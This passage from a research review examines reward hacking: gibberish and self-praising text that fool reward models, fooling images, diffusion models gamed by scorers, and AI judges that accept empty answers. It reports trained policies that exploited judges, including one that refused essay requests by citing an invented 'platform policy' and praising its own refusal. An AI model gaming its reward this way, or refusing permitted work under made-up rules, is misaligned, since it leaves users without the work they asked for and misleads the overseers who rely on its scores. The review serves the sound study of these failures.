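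The high-scoring strings don't seem to be isolated points, however. Training raised the score from −18 to above 43 through small updates, so there must be a path of gibberish that scores steadily higher. At the end of training, the best and worst of the eight responses to a prompt differed by less than two points on average. This could mean that many different strings score very highly or that the attacker was producing near copies of a few, and the published averages don't show which.

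### The effect of length

For the Llama-based model and the first kind of remapping, Zhang and colleagues also cut some of the winning responses short and scored what was left. The shortest pieces had negative scores on average, and longer ones fluctuated at low positive values. The average was about 7 at 1,792 tokens, less than half of GPT-5's, then jumped to above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

They conclude that the reward model's response to these patterns depends on the length of the sequence. That may be right, but cutting a response short also removes its ending. This type of reward model computes its score at the end of the response, so the content of the last 256 tokens could matter as much as their number. The attacker was also rewarded only for whole responses, so it was not trained to make the first half score well. Adding ordinary filler before the same ending would help to separate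 the effect of length from the effect of the ending.

Whichever explanation is correct, the jump counts against the idea that each token of gibberish adds a little undeserved reward. The score depends on how the parts of the text combine, and a search limited to short strings would not have found the jump.

### Why the searches found different things

The one-token search and the gibberish attack covered spaces of very different sizes. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000 one-token answers but about 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰ strings of 2,048 tokens. If a reward model's mistakes are rare but widely scattered, the larger space will contain far more of them, including far worse ones.

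Single tokens are also easier to score, because most are words or parts of words that appeared many times in the underlying language model's training data, and "love" is a natural reply to a request for one word. A string of 2,048 tokens from several languages and programming libraries is much further from the training distribution.

The gradient search on Starling 7B falls between the two. Its best string was gibberish and scored only a couple of points above ordinary text. The lead was probably small for several reasons. The string had 133 tokens, and even Zhang and colleagues' shortest pieces, at 256 tokens, scored badly although they came from successful attacks. The search also improved a single string by swapping tokens, which can leave it stuck where no single swap helps, while reinforcement learning sampled many whole responses and learned from all of them. Kwa and colleagues said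 that a stronger method might find more. Starling is also a different, older reward model with its own scale, so its score of 2.24 can't be compared directly with the 43.78 on the other model.

The amount of searching matters even for more ordinary attacks. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited rejected responses until they scored higher than the preferred ones. Some edits simply changed characters and words, while others used gradients or a second language model to replace tokens. The search could run for 512 rounds of 256 candidates, or about 131,000 candidates for one response. They found that smaller search budgets can make a model look more robust than it is. A search that finds no successful edit is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the search was large.

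### Would ordinary training find the gibberish?

A policy in ordinary training almost never writes a page of shuffled tokens, so it has no such pages to learn from. The remapping supplies them from the first step, because everything the attacker writes reaches the reward model as gibberish. In effect, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference policy with one that writes only nonsense and optimised from there.

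They did not report running the same training without the remapping, so their experiment doesn't prove that the search had to begin outside language. Other evidence suggests that it did. In Adv-RM, an earlier attack that also used reinforcement learning, the attacker wrote natural language directly, and the bad responses it found were readable. Even the garbled Reddit summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment consisted mostly of ordinary words.

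A KL penalty would be a further barrier. With β at 0.05, a lead of 26.3 points offsets about 526 nats of divergence. The 133-token string from Starling had a negative log-probability of 1,340 nats under an ordinary language model, or about 10 nats a token. At that rate, the figure for 2,048 tokens would be more than 20,000 nats. The real figure is probably lower, because the gibberish repeats itself and a language model soon starts to predict the repetition. A policy would also need less divergence to produce any of a large family of such strings than to produce one particular string. But the estimate would have to be about 40 times too high for the lead to outweigh the penalty.

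The choice of penalty may matter too. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran attacks in token space to compare KL penalties with Rényi divergence penalties. Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case, and its higher orders more heavily penalise making a rare response common. At order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), so it is closely related to the chi-squared penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommended. In these attacks, the higher-order penalties limited extreme rewards better than KL did and kept the proxy reward more in line with the gold reward.

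### Rewordings that reverse a preference

Some searches stay within natural language. Researchers start with a pair of normal responses that the reward model ranks correctly, then look for small changes that reverse the ranking without changing the meaning. *reWordBench* (2025) tested top models from RewardBench this way and found all of them brittle under minor changes.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) covers the same Llama-based Skywork model that the gibberish fooled. In one test, GPT-4o gradually reworded both responses in a pair, changing the words that most affected the score, until the ranking flipped or 15 rounds had passed. In another, the experimenters added a one-sentence warning to the better response and a one-sentence endorsement to the worse one. The pairs came from a harmlessness dataset published by Anthropic and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt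 models into common falsehoods. The last two columns of the table count only pairs that the reward model initially ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Test set | Ranked correctly at first | Reversed by rewording | Reversed by added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama-based, 8B | Harmlessness | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, Llama-based, 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
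| Skywork, Qwen-based, 4B | Harmlessness | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen-based, 4B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver 7B | Harmlessness | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Beaver 7B | TruthfulQA | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% |

These rates are high, but all three models' accuracy on TruthfulQA was well below 50% before any words were changed. The few pairs they ranked correctly may have had nearly equal scores, which a small change could reverse. Because the experiment counts reversals, it shows that the order of two responses is fragile, but not that the scores moved far.

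Some of the changes also arguably alter the meaning. In one example, adding the words "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading" to an answer with the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence made the reward model score it below an answer with a wrong date. A labeller who did not know the date might well have made the same choice. In another example, a reply advising deep breathing to someone who drinks to relax was reworded to open with "Wow". The advice is the same, but some people would mark the new version down for its tone.

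The added endorsements are among the more mundane exploits, and they work because the reward model gives higher scores to text that praises itself. The gradient search on the 2-billion-parameter model exploited the same weakness when it produced "This famous response WINS!" A policy could easily learn to do this in ordinary training, since a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" is normal English.

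Rewording the prompt can have a similar effect. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score how well a robot has carried out an instruction. Many general-purpose vision-language models gave a different verdict on the same behaviour when the instruction was reworded. Two models with dedicated reward training were much more consistent, and the experiments suggest that size alone does not make models consistent.

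A KL penalty offers little protection against these errors, just as it offers little against flattery and padding. The errors harm the user when they lead best-of-n to pick a worse answer because of its wording, but not when they only decide between two equally good phrasings.

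## Images: maximising a classifier compared with sampling from a generator

The thought experiment is about faces, and people can look at the images an optimiser produces. Networks that generate faces behave very differently from networks that score them, and a long-running argument about learned values depends on which kind of network is relevant.

### The argument over faces

Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If we left out just one part of it, such as boredom, the best possible future might be a single perfect moment repeated endlessly. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) answered that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But networks trained on faces do not leave out the nose. Almost none of the portraits on This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated faces,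 are obviously misshapen, although Grace reported once seeing one made of neon green goo.

Grace argues that a person writing down human values from memory can leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory can leave out the nose. A network that learns from many examples makes small errors instead, and Yudkowsky's examples do not show that small errors are disastrous.

Nate Soares replied that we should ask such a system for the most face-like thing possible. In the online discussion that followed, one commenter took this to mean the most probable point in a face generator's input, tried it on StyleGAN2-ADA, a generator of the kind behind the website, and got an ordinary human face. Others thought Soares meant the image that scores highest on a network that recognises faces, and expected it to look inhuman. The first commenter had also considered this reading, but asked why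 it was relevant, since nobody uses face generators that way. The reply was that an AI system pursuing a goal looks for whatever scores highest on that goal, whether or not it is typical.

### Two different operations

StyleGAN has two networks that are trained together. The generator makes images of faces from random numbers, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from photographs. To generate a new face after training, a user samples a few hundred numbers from bell curves and runs them through the generator once. The commenter set all the numbers to zero because that is the most probable value for each. This procedure never compares images to see which is more face-like.

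Maximising a classifier starts with an image, such as random static, and a network that scores how much it looks like a face. The network's gradient shows how the score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. A program shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Nothing in the procedure requires the image to resemble a photograph.

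Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(image given face) = P(image) × P(face given image) / P(face).

A face generator approximates P(image given face), while a classifier learns only P(face given image). An image of static can therefore get a very high face score even though a generator would almost never produce it, because its P(image) is tiny.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty combines maximising with sampling. Suppose the reference policy generates images of every kind, and the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's face probability. When β is 1, we get the ideal policy by multiplying each image's original probability by P(face given image) and rescaling. This is Bayes' rule, so the ideal policy is a generator of faces. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches one that only maximises the classifier's face probability.

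The form of the reward also matters. The next table assumes that the classifier gives a patch of static a 99.99% chance of being a face and a real face a 99% chance. It shows the factor by which the ideal policy multiplies the static's probability relative to the real face's.

| β | Reward is the log of the probability | Reward is the log of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | about 10²⁰ |
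| 0.01 | 2.7 | about 10²⁰⁰ |

The log of a probability cannot go above zero, so the static gains very little at first, whereas log odds have no maximum. Differences between Bradley-Terry scores are also log odds, so reward models belong in the right-hand column. A policy trained against a reward model starts as a sampler and becomes more like the maximiser as the penalty weakens.

Grace's evidence is about sampling. It shows that a network can learn a complicated concept without dropping an essential feature, which counts against the fragility argument. One commenter defended the essay on these grounds, noting that it never claimed discriminators could withstand optimisation.

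### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) searched for images that maximise the scores of two well-known classifiers. LeNet recognises handwritten digits and was trained on 60,000 of them. AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and was trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection.

Most of the searches used an evolutionary algorithm, which stored the best image so far for each class. It repeatedly picked a stored image at random, changed it slightly, and replaced the stored image for any class in which the new one scored higher. One version changed individual pixel values, while the other changed a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

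| Classifier and type of image | Generations of search | Median confidence in the target class |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, individual pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet, regular patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, individual pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet, regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The pixel-by-pixel images looked like television static, and the others looked like abstract designs. Even the weakest search in the table found images that AlexNet assigned to 45 of its classes with at least 99% confidence.

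Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures. On the website Picbreeder, visitors had evolved recognisable objects from the same kind of regular patterns by repeatedly choosing the images they liked. When images were selected by a classifier's confidence instead, they needed only the features that distinguish one class from the others. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many images repeated such a feature, and removing the extra copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. A galaxy of tiny smiley faces would similarly contain many copies of the distinctive feature and no people.

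These images show that alien optima exist for image classifiers. However, AlexNet's probabilities must add up to 100% across its classes, with no "none of these" option, so high confidence in "starfish" only means that no other class fits nearly as well. Natural photographs also got about as much confidence as the regular patterns did. Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, the experiment could not show static scoring far above good photographs, as gibberish did above GPT-5's answers on one of the Skywork reward models.

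When Nguyen and colleagues used gradients instead of evolution, they again reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. Adding a term that discouraged extreme pixel values, rather like a crude KL penalty, made the images easier to recognise and lowered the confidence slightly.

Some fooling images worked on several classifiers. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved to fool GoogLeNet, a different network trained on the same photographs. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would match about 0.1%. When the scores of three networks were averaged, the search still found images for 231 classes with an average confidence of at least 90% after 4,000 generations.

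Nguyen and colleagues retrained the classifier with an added class for fooling images, then repeated the search. Fifteen rounds of this made no difference for LeNet, but a single round reduced AlexNet's median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the drawing method, so it might do no better against a search that drew its images in another way.

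### Why classifiers make these mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that this happens because a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, although its training examples fill only a small part of it. The region it labels "starfish" may be much larger than the region containing starfish photographs. An image far from any starfish photograph can therefore lie deep inside the classifier's "starfish" region and score very highly.

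Other researchers have studied photographs that a classifier puts in the wrong class after changes too small for people to notice. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* contrasts two explanations. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argue that classifiers use patterns that really do predict the class but that people overlook. They trained a new network only on altered pictures with labels that looked wrong. In a simplified version, birds altered to be classified as bicycles were labelled "bicycle", and vice versa. The new network still classified unaltered pictures well, so the alterations must have contained information that applies to real birds and bicycles.

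Justin Gilmer and colleagues emphasise the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones. But most of the axes of its decision boundary were wrong, so it misclassified some points on each sphere.

A simplified rule shows how this can happen. It squares each of a point's coordinates, multiplies each square by a weight, and adds up the results. If the total is below 1, it assigns the point to the inner sphere. The rule is correct everywhere only if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. With hundreds of dimensions, a random point's length is spread over many coordinates, so its total depends mainly on the average weight. If that average is 0.8, the rule is right almost every time. But if one weight is 1.5, the point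 on the inner sphere that lies along that weight's axis gets a total of 1.5 and the wrong label. Random sampling will practically never produce that point, but a search could find it directly.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, reward models trained on similar comparisons should share many of their errors, because the errors come from the data. This would also explain why fooling images transfer between networks. If Gilmer and colleagues are right, a reward model could pass millions of random tests and still have mistakes that a search finds easily. Both explanations could apply to the same classifier. Neither is mainly about static, which Nguyen and colleagues' explanation seems to address most directly.

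### Classifiers whose mistakes people share

Adversarial training can make image classifiers rely more on what people see. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a digit classifier that Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained this way. Fooling it took much larger changes to the image, and many were meaningful, such as erasing some of a 9's loop so that it looked like a 4 or a 7. Some less meaningful marks remained, and Madry and colleagues warned that other kinds of attack could still succeed.

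Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo tested whether changes that fool such classifiers also affect people. They measured a change by squaring the difference in every colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root. On this scale, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. They used classifiers trained to resist changes of up to 1, 3 or 10, then searched for changes of up to 30 that altered the classifiers' outputs. A change of 30 shifts a typical colour value by about 8% of its full range.

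The small changes found by the search can make a picture of one animal look like another to people as well as to the classifiers. They altered the judgements of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect.

After adversarial training, a search against the classifier found changes that people would also respond to. This is encouraging evidence that such training can remove alien optima, and it favours Christiano's side of the squiggles disagreement. But the search stayed close to real photographs, and static and molecular smileys are much further away. The optimiser can also still exploit errors that the classifier shares with people. A policy that did so would mislead its human supervisors as well as its scorer, so checks by the supervisors would not reveal the problem.

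### Image generators trained against a score

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). Diffusion models start from random static and remove noise in a series of steps, and DDPO treats each step as a decision. Only the finished picture receives a reward, and training makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. Because each step adds a known amount of bell-curve noise to the network's output, the algorithm can calculate the step's probability exactly.

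The experiments used four rewards. One favoured small image files and another favoured large ones. The third was the score from an aesthetic model trained on 176,000 human ratings. For the fourth, the vision-language model LLaVA described the picture, and another program measured how closely the description matched the prompt.

The project page, also titled *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, reports that training on any of these rewards eventually destroyed all meaningful image content. This is unsurprising for file size, since a blank picture compresses extremely well and static compresses very badly, so training was approaching the true optimum of a reward that has little to do with picture quality. The aesthetic result is closer to the smiley-face argument, because the score came from human judgements and ordinary reinforcement learning still produced pictures with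 no recognisable content.

When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the policy learned to draw text that loosely resembled the number, and LLaVA accepted this as correct.

A KL penalty can prevent some of this. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) gives the same penalised objective for images that RLHF uses for text. Developers usually cannot calculate the divergence between two models' finished images, so they penalise the divergence at each denoising step instead. The sum over all steps is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images, so it is a conservative substitute.

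The penalty need not reduce the reward much. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) includes results for an image model trained on PickScore, a scorer based on people's preferences. The score rose from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it, so the penalty reduced the gain by less than a tenth. The same paper treats white backgrounds as a sign of reward hacking, and its adaptive version of the penalty reduced them while keeping rewards high. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) also tracks whiteness, along with brightness, saturation, contrast and colourfulness, because reward hacking can push these to extremes.

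### What the over-optimised pictures look like

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro against several scorers and examined the resulting pictures. Training against HPS, a scorer based on human preferences, led to vivid, over-saturated colours and unrealistic backgrounds. Training against GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, led to simpler scenes centred on those objects. So did training against ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

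Optimising for each of the three rewards also produced pictures with structural faults, including duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues tested the scorers on 202 pairs of pictures, each pairing a picture that had such faults with a clean one. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance. The LAION aesthetic scorer did so in only 84 pairs, and ImageReward, the most accurate of the existing scorers, did so in 133.

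HPS therefore mostly fails to penalise warped limbs, though it does not seem to reward them as such, so optimisation does little to remove them. This blind spot is milder than the failure described in the smiley-face argument, in which the scorer gives the bad picture a much higher score than the good one.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) says that reward hacking in image generation occurs when scores rise but people judge the images to be worse. Hong and colleagues measured quality mainly with other models and their own inspection, and GPT-4o's ratings were mixed.

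| Reward used in training | Realism, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Aesthetics, 1B model | Aesthetics, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.379 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.612 | 0.653 |
| GDino | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.440 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 | 0.506 | 0.598 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.661 | 0.547 | 0.582 |

Every reward improved the smaller model's realism, which was low to begin with. For the larger model, HPS made pictures more attractive but less realistic, which is clearer evidence of overoptimisation. Janus-Pro may already have had some of the structural faults, which training failed to correct.

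ArtifactReward, in the last row, is Hong and colleagues' partial remedy. Its reward is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic faults. An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question using about 200 example pictures. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, and adding it to HPS raised realism at both model sizes but somewhat reduced aesthetics.

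### Where text differs

Staying close to a generator's usual output works well for faces because people want a typical face. In the discussion of Grace's essay, one participant argued that the face example therefore hides a trade-off between quality and typicality. The participant predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce nightmarish faces if a classifier steered it towards them. People often want answers that are better than typical text, so a strong KL penalty may suppress good answers as well as strange ones. The most probable text is also often a poor answer, such as a single word or an endlessly repeated phrase, so the commenter's StyleGAN experiment has no useful equivalent for language.

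Optimisers can also follow a score more directly in images than in text, because pixel values vary continuously and some methods for training image generators pass the scorer's gradient straight into the generator. Hong and colleagues cite a hypothesis that these methods are more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning, which uses only the score. Text is made of separate tokens, so a policy cannot raise its reward through thousands of changes that are each too small to see. Adversarial training is also harder to transfer to language reward models, because swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

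The scorers differ too. LAION's aesthetic scorer is a linear formula applied to features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Language reward models start out with much broader knowledge. The closest text equivalent of a fooling image is the gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers, because the remapping kept the attacker's output unreadable throughout.

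## AI judges as the source of reward

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that capable AI judges approve some responses that any person would reject, and that ordinary reinforcement learning finds some of these responses. This happens despite abilities that scalar reward models lack and that we might expect to make a judge much harder to exploit. A judge can follow written instructions, compare a response with a known answer and reason before it gives a verdict.

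### Ten answers with nothing in them

In the simplest arrangement, the judge receives a question, a reference answer known to be correct, and the policy's response. It decides whether the response reaches the same answer as the reference, so it doesn't have to solve the question itself. A "yes" becomes a reward of 1 and a "no" becomes 0. Developers use a judge because a simple program may not recognise the same answer written in a different form.

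Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges with ten responses that contain no answer. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three were the English openers "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution", and three were words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They tried each response on about 18,000 questions from five test sets, which covered general reasoning and mathematics from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME). The prompt for the general-purpose judges required a "no" whenever a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every "yes" was an error.

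| Judge | Average share of empty answers accepted | Worst single case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

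The paper's headline figure is an error rate of up to 80%, close to the average for Llama 3 70B, which accepted a blank space as the correct answer to 95.1% of the AIME problems. Specialised judges trained to check answers mostly did better, but one of them, General-Verifier, still accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the AIME problems.

### A policy that found the phrase by itself

Zhao and colleagues found the problem by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. When they gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions, it answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and the rest with similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

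This run is better evidence than the gibberish that beat GPT-5 about whether training can find such outputs, because nobody remapped the policy's output or gave it the phrase. The policy probably found the phrase easily, since a model that often begins a solution with "Thought Process:" only has to stop there once, by chance, to collect a reward. The run did include a KL penalty, but with β at 0.01, a reward difference of 1 outweighs any gap in log-probability below 100 nats, and the gap for stopping early is surely far smaller.

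Every "yes" from the judge is worth 1, so the opener could never outscore a correct answer. It won because the policy could not reliably produce correct answers. If the policy solves 40% of the questions and the judge accepts the opener on 90% of them, an honest attempt averages 0.4 and the opener averages 0.9. The smiley-face argument therefore needs only errors that tie with the best genuine answers, provided the policy can produce the errors more easily.

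Li, Wu and Liu (2025) report several more collapsed runs in *AdvJudge-Zero*. They trained a small policy (half a billion parameters) on 500 mathematics problems, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge. They did ten runs and counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly approved at least 200 of the policy's 8,000 outputs. Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten on GSM8K. Across both sets, 88% of the wrongly approved outputs were empty.

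The threshold for "collapse" is low, at 2.5% of outputs, and the average run had 655 false approvals, or about 8%. Most of these runs were much milder than the one Zhao and colleagues saw. Half the runs on the first set of problems avoided collapse under the same settings as the rest, so whether a policy learns to exploit the flaw seems to depend partly on what it happens to try early on. A stronger policy also has less to gain from cheating. Three runs by Li and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter policy gave 96, 164 and 191 false approvals.

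These outputs are neither gibberish nor ordinary human faults. "Thought process:" is plain English and an empty reply is not especially strange, but no labeller would mark either as the right answer to a mathematics problem.

### Judges that fill in the missing answer

Oddly, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge made five times as many errors as the 7-billion one. Across seven sizes of Qwen2.5, errors were lowest in the smallest model, rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model's result means little, because its judgments barely agreed with GPT-4o's on ordinary responses.

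Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves, then compare that solution, instead of the response, with the reference answer. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference answer. The 72-billion-parameter model's error rate dropped from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a harder mathematics set. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so solving the question can't be the whole explanation.

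Asking the judge to reason first did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues had judges think step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's overall error rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but its error rate on GSM8K rose to 95.5%. The 7-billion-parameter model's overall error rate more than tripled, to 40.4%. Reasoning may give a judge more opportunity to work out the answer that the response left out.

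Two other experiments fit this explanation. When Li and colleagues used General-Verifier as the source of reward, all five runs collapsed, because the verifier made up an answer while scoring an unfinished solution and then approved it. Yu and colleagues' own judge scored 95.0% of criteria correctly on normal responses. They audited it with 1,000 deliberately bad responses, a quarter of which discussed the problem at length but never gave a final answer.

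| Type of bad response | Undeserved credit, usual set-up | Undeserved credit when the scorer also sees the target answers |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| Off the topic | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Written to mislead the judge | 18.0% | 22.4% |

In one example, the question is which part of a coal-fired power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The response describes burning coal and "the main heat exchange vessel", then says the exact label depends on the terminology. A judge gave the response full credit, although it never uses the word "boiler". When a language model instead had to extract the stated answer for a program to check, it found none, and the response scored zero.

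Knowing the correct answer can therefore make a judge easier to fool, because someone who knows that the answer is a boiler can easily read "boiler" into a vague description. Yu and colleagues constructed these responses, so the audit doesn't show how often training would produce them. But for a policy that can't solve the problem, an 11.5% chance of credit for an evasive answer is a substantial reward.

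### What retraining the judge achieved

To repair the flaw, Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 existing examples of judged answers and added 20,000 new ones, each consisting of the first sentence of a model's solution, labelled "no". One of these sentences described the task, which was to work out three statistics about some students' donations, but included none of the statistics. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the combined set and called the results Master-RMs.

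The 7-billion-parameter version accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, and 2.9% in the worst case. None of the ten appeared in the added data, and the judge rejected even punctuation, which looks nothing like the opening sentences in that data. On 500 ordinary responses, it agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did, so it wasn't simply rejecting everything.

The added examples explain only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, trained from the same base model on the same 160,000 examples without the additions, already averaged 1.1%. The additions mainly improved the worst case, which was 11.5% for Multi-sub RM. Zhao and colleagues chose the ten test responses in advance and did not search for new ones that would beat the retrained judge. They also did not report training a policy against it, which would have been the most direct test.

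Later work has found many more short token patterns that flip judges' verdicts, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on judges more widely. Li and colleagues tried a large pool of such strings on the 7-billion-parameter Master-RM. For 2% to 10% of the questions, depending on the test set, at least one string in the pool flipped the verdict. They had found the strings by searching other judges, so a search aimed at Master-RM might find more effective ones. Its near-zero error rate on ten fixed strings shows that it learned to reject a type of response, but does not rule out other weaknesses.

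Li and colleagues ran the missing training test with their own Qwen3 judge. They fine-tuned it to reject strings from their search, and none of the 20 training runs against it collapsed. False approvals of empty outputs fell from 11,594 to 74. In these short mathematics runs with small policies, retraining the judge blocked the exploit that policies had been finding.

### Fake endings and invented rules

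Judges that compare responses on open-ended tasks have been exploitable for longer. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt, could beat real chatbots on public tests that used AI judges. It had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, even after correcting for length, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. But people designed the reply for this purpose, so the result shows that such exploits exist, not that a model optimised against the judge would find them.

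Arena-Hard has since moved to a second version, with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the usual judge, but this did not solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that, by refusing to write, beat the test's baseline model about 90% of the time on creative writing.

The researchers' gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores and then trained policies against the smaller judges, without intending to attack the test. Some of the smaller judges gave only a score, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning.

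The policies trained against score-only judges earned almost the maximum reward from those judges, but their gold scores followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Training against the reasoning judges appeared to succeed. The gold score kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster.

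Liu and colleagues then read outputs from the policy based on Llama 3.1 8B. One user had asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The policy replied that "platform policy" did not allow it to write text. It then added a line announcing the end of the response, a comment praising the refusal as correct, and a made-up policy that prohibited exactly this request. All 100 outputs they inspected used the same strategy.

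The gold judge's prompt already contained rules against this kind of manipulation, because earlier runs had produced similar tricks. Liu and colleagues added rules aimed at this specific pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1 in Arena-Hard, even though GPT-4.1 is a different model and was comparing pairs of responses to different prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs, scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, compared with 86.8% for OpenAI's o3. This policy invented extra requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

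This is among the clearest evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning, starting from an ordinary chatbot, can produce responses that are useless to the user but score close to those of the best models in the world. The policies based on Qwen models scored much lower on Arena-Hard, however. Each element of the responses, including the bureaucratic excuse and the self-praise, is recognisably human, but the combination is strange, and no labeller who had asked for an essay would prefer it.

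It also weakens the usual test for overoptimisation. In earlier experiments a falling gold score revealed the problem, but here the gold score rose as the answers became worthless. Raychev and colleagues had found that verdict-only judges often produced policies with higher peak gold ratings than reasoning judges did, and Liu and colleagues found the reverse. Gold ratings can't show which kind of judge is better if a policy can get high ones by fraud. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which checks its training judge against a stronger one from another model family, acknowledges that this method can't rule out the possibility that the gold judge's errors change along with the policy.

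### Rubrics

A rubric gives the judge less freedom, because the judge has to check whether a response meets each item on a list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which each criterion has a weight and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and the response meets the first two criteria, the reward is 5/6, or about 0.83.

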